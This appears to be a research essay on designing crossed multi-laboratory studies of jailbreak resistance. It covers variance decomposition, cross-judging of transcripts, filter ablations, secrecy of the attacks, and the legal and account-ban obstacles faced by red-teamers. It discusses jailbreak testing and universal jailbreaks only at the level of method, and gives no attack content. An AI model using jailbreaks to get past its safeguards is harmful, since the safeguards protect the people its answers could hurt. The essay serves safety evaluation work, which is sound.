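No one appears to have published a full interlaboratory study of jailbreak resistance. The network may already have the data for a very small one, because in February 2025 Singapore and Japan both ran the Japanese attacks on the same two models, and Singapore and Australia did the same with the Mandarin attacks.

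## A test design that separates developers from laboratories

To find out whether a gap between two developers is real, several laboratories would each have to test both developers' systems. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every laboratory tests every system. It shows how much of the gap stays the same whoever runs the test.

### How the study would run

An organiser chooses 200 harmful requests and one jailbreak, and keeps them secret from the developers. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for a fair comparison, the laboratories must use the same requests, the same definition of a harmful answer and the same attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts. The organiser therefore sends every laboratory identical disguised requests, a written definition and settings. All the laboratories run the test in the same few weeks and switch between systems in random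 order, so that an update to one system affects their results about equally. Each laboratory collects five answers to every request from every system.

The laboratories keep their own software, accounts and judges so that the test can measure how much these affect the results. Jaljuli, Kafkafi and colleagues (2023) took the same approach in *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved*, repeating earlier mouse experiments in three laboratories. Two of the laboratories were at the same university, and the researchers deliberately did not coordinate those two.

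### Why some laboratory effects cancel

The result for one answer is a sum of five parts:

result = S + L + I + R + e.

S is the average success rate on the system. L is the laboratory effect, which raises or lowers a laboratory's results by the same amount on every system. I is the system-by-laboratory interaction, the part of a laboratory's effect that varies by system. R is how much easier or harder the request is than average, and e is chance. The ISO model for the coal trial had no interaction term because it described one material at a time.

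When one laboratory tries the same request on systems A and B, the difference between the results is

B − A = (S_B − S_A) + (I_B − I_A) + (e_B − e_A).

L and R are the same in both results, so they cancel. A laboratory whose methods add five points to every system's success rate still reports the right gap. But if its judge misclassifies only system A's cautious refusals as compliance, and this adds five points to A's rate alone, the gap is wrong by five points. One laboratory can't detect this error from its own success rates, because those rates always combine S and I.

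An interaction can even reverse a result. *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* reports that when three laboratories compared how often two strains of mice reared up on their hind legs, one found lower numbers in the first strain, another found higher numbers, and the third found no difference. Careful standardisation doesn't always help. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study by Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek in which three laboratories tried to match their equipment, procedures and animal care. On one of the behaviours they measured, the difference between strains still depended strongly on the laboratory.

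Some interactions appear only because of the scale used. If the true success rates are 14% for system A and 40% for system B, a laboratory that misses half of all successes on both will report 7% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 13, but B's rate is still almost three times A's. Laboratories that disagree about the gap in percentage points should check whether they agree about the ratio.

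### Two studies with the same average gap

Suppose three laboratories run the test and agree closely about the gap. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 12% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| System B | 40% | 46% | 34% | 40% |
| Gap (points) | 28 | 26 | 24 | 26 |

The 95% interval for the average gap is

26 ± t × s / √n,

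where n is the number of laboratories and s is the standard deviation of their gaps, here 2 points. The multiplier t allows for having estimated s from so few laboratories, and is 4.30 when there are three. The margin is 4.30 × 2 / √3, or about 5 points, so the interval runs from 21 to 31. Chance alone could give the gaps a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points, since each laboratory collected 1,000 answers from each system. The results therefore show no sign of an interaction.

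They also show why it helps to have every laboratory test both systems. If laboratory 2 had tested only A and laboratory 3 only B, the gap would have been 14 points. With the roles swapped, it would have been 36.

Now suppose the laboratories get the same two averages but disagree about the gap.

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 14% | 24% | 14% |
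| System B | 52% | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| Gap (points) | 48 | 26 | 4 | 26 |

The standard deviation of the gaps is now 22 points, and the margin is 4.30 × 22 / √3, or about 55 points. The interval runs from −29 to 81, so the study doesn't establish that system B is weaker. All three laboratories found B weaker, but if each were equally likely to find either system weaker, all three would agree a quarter of the time.

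Working alone and allowing only for chance, laboratory 1 would report a gap of 48 points with a margin of about 3, and laboratory 3 a gap of 4 points with a margin of about 4. Collecting more answers would shrink both margins without bringing the two estimates closer together. Even with unlimited answers, the margin for the average gap would be about 54 points.

Comparing only the laboratories' overall averages would miss the problem. Their success rates average 28%, 27% and 26% across the two systems, so L is close to zero for all three and nearly all the disagreement is interaction between laboratory and system.

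The wide interval is an estimate of the gap that laboratories in general would find. The average gap across these three laboratories is known to within about 2 points. That would be enough for someone interested only in their results, but a difference in safety should also show up when another competent laboratory runs the test.

### How large real interactions are

In the mouse experiments, interactions often made results from a single laboratory misleading. Jaljuli and colleagues re-examined 152 comparisons from earlier studies and counted a result as replicable if it was statistically significant across their three laboratories after allowing for interactions. By this standard 99 were not replicable, though 59 of those had been significant in the original laboratory.

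Nobody has measured the interaction for jailbreak tests, but Messing (2026) measured a comparable one for coding agents. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The trials used six harnesses, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Changing the harness helped some models more than others, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The gap between two models would therefore vary from one harness to another with a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained separate after Messing included the interaction.

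An interaction of that size wouldn't reverse a 26-point gap, but it could easily reverse a gap of three or four points. Jailbreak tests could have larger interactions, because they also depend on judges that make different errors on different systems.

### Having every judge score every transcript

When laboratories disagree, the cause may be how they collected the answers or how they judged them. To separate these causes, they can exchange transcripts and have each laboratory's judge score all the answers without being told which system or laboratory they came from. If three laboratories test two systems and collect 6,000 answers in total, their three judges give 18,000 verdicts, and the systems don't have to answer anything more.

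The exchange might give the following gaps for the laboratories that disagreed. The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the gaps they originally reported.

| Answers collected by | Gap with judge 1 | Gap with judge 2 | Gap with judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 48 | 27 | 5 |
| Laboratory 2 | 47 | 26 | 3 |
| Laboratory 3 | 46 | 25 | 4 |

The gap changes greatly with the judge but hardly depends on who collected the answers. The laboratories evidently attacked the systems equally well, so they can concentrate on their judges. If the gap had depended on who collected the answers and not on the judge, they would have looked for differences in software, accounts or the handling of blocked answers.

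The table doesn't show which judge is right. To find out, people have to score some answers from each system. Their scores also provide the error rates needed to correct the judges' results. To get the most from this scoring, Shen and colleagues divide answers into groups, score more answers from the groups where the scores are most uncertain, and weight each group by its size. Laboratories could have people read many of the answers on which the judges disagree and a smaller random sample of those on which they agree. The second sample is needed because the judges can all make the same mistake.

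When laboratories disagree because of how they collected the answers, testing a frozen open-weight model as a reference helps them find the cause. Suppose the three laboratories get similar results on the frozen model (30%, 31% and 29%) but disagree about system A. Their attack software probably works equally well, so they should check whether company A treats their accounts differently or changed its system during the test.

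### How many laboratories and requests

The number of laboratories matters most when the interaction is large. The table gives the margin for the average gap in three situations: the laboratories that agreed, an interaction like the one on Terminal-Bench, and the laboratories that disagreed. The standard deviations include variation due to chance.

| Laboratories | Gaps vary by 2 points | Gaps vary by 5.3 points | Gaps vary by 22 points |
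|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±5 | ±13 | ±55 |
| 5 | ±2.5 | ±7 | ±27 |
| 8 | ±1.7 | ±4 | ±18 |
| 12 | ±1.3 | ±3 | ±14 |

Going from three laboratories to five halves the margin, partly because t falls from 4.30 to 2.78. In the worst of these situations, six laboratories would be enough to distinguish a 26-point gap from zero.

Testing more systems also helps, because each one adds information about how much the laboratories' effects vary. With four systems instead of two, t for three laboratories falls from 4.30 to 2.45, and the margin falls from 55 points to 31. This assumes that the interaction is equally large for all systems, which may not be true if some are almost never broken, since laboratories' results for those systems can't differ much.

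The number of requests affects a different kind of error. The model above treats a hard request as equally hard for both systems, but a request may be difficult for A and easy for B. The variance of the average gap is then approximately

2σ_I² / n + σ_D² / N + c² / (n × N × k),

where n is the number of laboratories, N the number of requests and k the number of answers per request. σ_I² is the variance of the interaction, σ_D² is how much the true gap varies between requests, and c² is the chance variance when there is one answer from each system.

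Suppose the true gap varies across requests with a standard deviation of 40 points. With 200 requests, this variation alone gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 40 / √200, or about 5.5 points. Because all the laboratories use the same requests, they share this error, and it doesn't appear in the spread of their results. The margin of 5 points for the laboratories that agreed therefore applies only to those 200 requests.

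*New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the broader population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one developer's system resists requests about chemical weapons better than another's is about the broader population, so it needs the interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider.

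Asking 1,000 requests once each would produce the same number of answers and reduce the margin from the choice of requests to about 2.5 points. Five answers per request still help estimate how often an attacker who retries would succeed. A sensible compromise might be 400 requests with two or three answers each, if the organiser can find that many suitable requests. The organiser should draw them at random from a larger pool, because adding near-copies of the same request would make the test look more precise without covering more kinds of harm.

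### Using a first run to plan the next

All these choices depend on variances that nobody knows before testing. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1970s for psychological and educational tests, estimates them in a first study. As *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) explains, the theory begins by defining all the measurements that would be acceptable. It then divides the variance of the results among the thing being measured, the conditions that vary (called facets) and their interactions. In a jailbreak study, the systems are the things being measured, and the laboratories, judges and requests are facets. A decision study then uses the estimated variances to predict how precise other designs would be.

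One common summary is the generalizability coefficient,

G = V / (V + W / n),

where V is the variance due to real differences, W is the variance of the error with one condition, and n is the number of conditions averaged. A value of 1 means that other conditions would give the same ordering. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, scores averaged over two writing tasks and two raters had a coefficient of 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters.

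*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used a crossed design to study what AI models appear to prefer. It put the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, to eight models in five kinds of prompt, five times each. Three of the models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the kind of prompt. The coefficient for a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348 with five kinds of prompt, which implies that W is about 9.4 times V. A coefficient of 0.80 requires W / n to be a quarter of V, so a study would need 9.4 / 0.25, or about 38, kinds of prompt.

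Preferences are probably harder to measure than compliance with a harmful request, so jailbreak tests may need far fewer laboratories than that. But Hung's result shows why researchers should measure the interaction before assuming it is small, since five kinds of prompt might otherwise have seemed enough.

Messing applied the theory to AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, in work that MLCommons funded. Three AI judges scored 141 answers from four companies' models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions made almost no difference by itself, though it affected some judges more than others.

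Messing's decision study predicted that three judges, each with three versions of the instructions, would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one version, at nine times the cost. A design with five versions and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 5%. However, Messing's model leaves out the interaction between systems and judges, which matters most for comparing developers, so a pilot for a crossed jailbreak study would have to measure it.

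MLCommons is using the same approach to plan its next jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0 as a "design study", a first run that estimates how much variance each part of the benchmark contributes. They plan to enlarge the parts that limit the benchmark's precision. The plain requests are the smallest sample, so their number is the easiest to increase. Version 1.1 will also draw these requests from MLCommons' official private set, have people score and review more answers, and use a redesigned judge.

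These changes should make comparisons within the benchmark more precise. They can't show how much the results depend on how MLCommons runs the test, because a study by a single organisation has no variation between laboratories to measure.

### Finding out why a gap exists

A crossed design can show that a gap is real, but not what caused it. Every laboratory would find the same gap whether System A had better safety training, better filters or both. To identify the cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep everything else the same.

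Filters are the easiest part to change. Suppose the laboratories repeat the test with each company's filters switched off.

| | Filters on | Filters off | Reduction due to filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 14% | 38% | 24 points |
| System B | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Gap | 26 points | 4 points | 22 points |

In this invented example, A's better filters account for 22 of the 26 points, and the models themselves are almost equally vulnerable. This comparison also cancels more laboratory error than the original one. If a laboratory's judge adds five points to A's rate whether the filters are on or off, the estimate of how much the filters reduce A's rate is still correct.

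The number of percentage points a filter removes depends on how many attacks reach it, so A's filters might not remove 24 points on another system. They removed about 63% of the successful attacks. If they removed the same share on system B, B's success rate would fall from 42% to about 15%. Company A could check this by running its filters on system B's transcripts, if the filters need only the text and not the model's internal activity.

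Testing the effect of a training step is harder. Two of the models in Hung's study, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes 3, share the same pretrained model and differ only in post-training, so pretraining can't explain any difference between them. But the two companies' post-training differs in many ways, so comparing the models can't show which method caused a difference. To test a single method, a developer would need to train several copies of a model with it and several without it, because even repeating the same training can change which jailbreaks work.

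Researchers can also change the attack. Maple and colleagues may test whether models refuse because of a jailbreak's form or the harmful request inside it. The results could explain some of the negative Resilience Gaps without help from the developers.

### Keeping the attacks secret

The study works only if no developer has prepared for its attacks. Every additional laboratory makes a leak more likely, and each attack on a closed system passes through the developer's servers. MLCommons withholds its attacks from the public but lets authorised auditors examine the evidence, so outsiders can check the work. A developer could still recognise the attacks in its own traffic.

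NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, is a partial precedent (NIST, 2026). Companies submit their models to NIST, which tests them on data the companies never see and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and none of its stated purposes concerns jailbreaks. A jailbreak study run this way would require companies to submit their filters along with their models, which they may be unwilling to do.

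Running the study within a few weeks is a simpler safeguard. The developers might still see the attacks, but they would have little time to respond. The organiser could hold back half the requests until the final week and check whether success rates had fallen on those too. After the study, the organiser should share the attacks with the developers so they can fix the weaknesses, and should write new attacks for the next round.

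### Account bans and legal restrictions

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that trying to get harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A ban can also distort the comparison. If company A bans a laboratory halfway through testing and company B doesn't, the laboratory will have complete results only for B.

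Developers could give the laboratories research accounts that are exempt from bans but otherwise have the same safeguards as ordinary accounts. The laboratories should test a small sample through ordinary accounts to check that both kinds of account behave alike. They should also report how quickly ordinary accounts were banned, since the attack success rate doesn't measure this.

Confidentiality agreements could prevent the exchange of transcripts. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbid participants to disclose their findings without permission. It is unclear whether participants may even tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement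 and lets researchers report the jailbreak to other affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the harmful details confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want an independent organisation to receive jailbreaks, grade them consistently and notify every affected company. In July 2026, university researchers took a step towards this with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. An independent organisation could also hold a crossed study's requests and transcripts. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he has direct experience of the problem and a stake in how companies solve it.

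Laboratories have the most difficulty getting access to the models with the greatest measured weaknesses. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, whose models had universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Laboratories could test these companies' products as ordinary customers, but they would have no protection from bans and couldn't ask for the filters to be switched off.

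### Cost

The computing bill is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Based on the costs that Timm and colleagues report, their random search of 1,000 jailbreaks cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A study with one jailbreak and 3,000 answers per system should be much cheaper to run. Staff time, secure storage and expert labelling would probably cost more than the computing.

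It may be harder to find laboratories willing to take part. Jaljuli and colleagues describe the same obstacle in their own field, where researchers need larger budgets and have to recruit partners before they have any findings to show. They suggest measuring the interaction in a few studies with several laboratories, then using it to widen the margins of error in later studies by single laboratories. When they applied this to the earlier mouse experiments, the share of non-replicable results that passed as discoveries fell from 59.6% to 12.1%, but the share of replicable results detected also fell, from 87% to 66%.

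Jailbreak testers could do the same. If the interaction were as large as on Terminal-Bench, a laboratory working alone would report a 26-point gap with a margin of about 10 points instead of 4. The adjustment assumes that the new systems and judges resemble those in the earlier study, so laboratories would have to measure the interaction again as they change.
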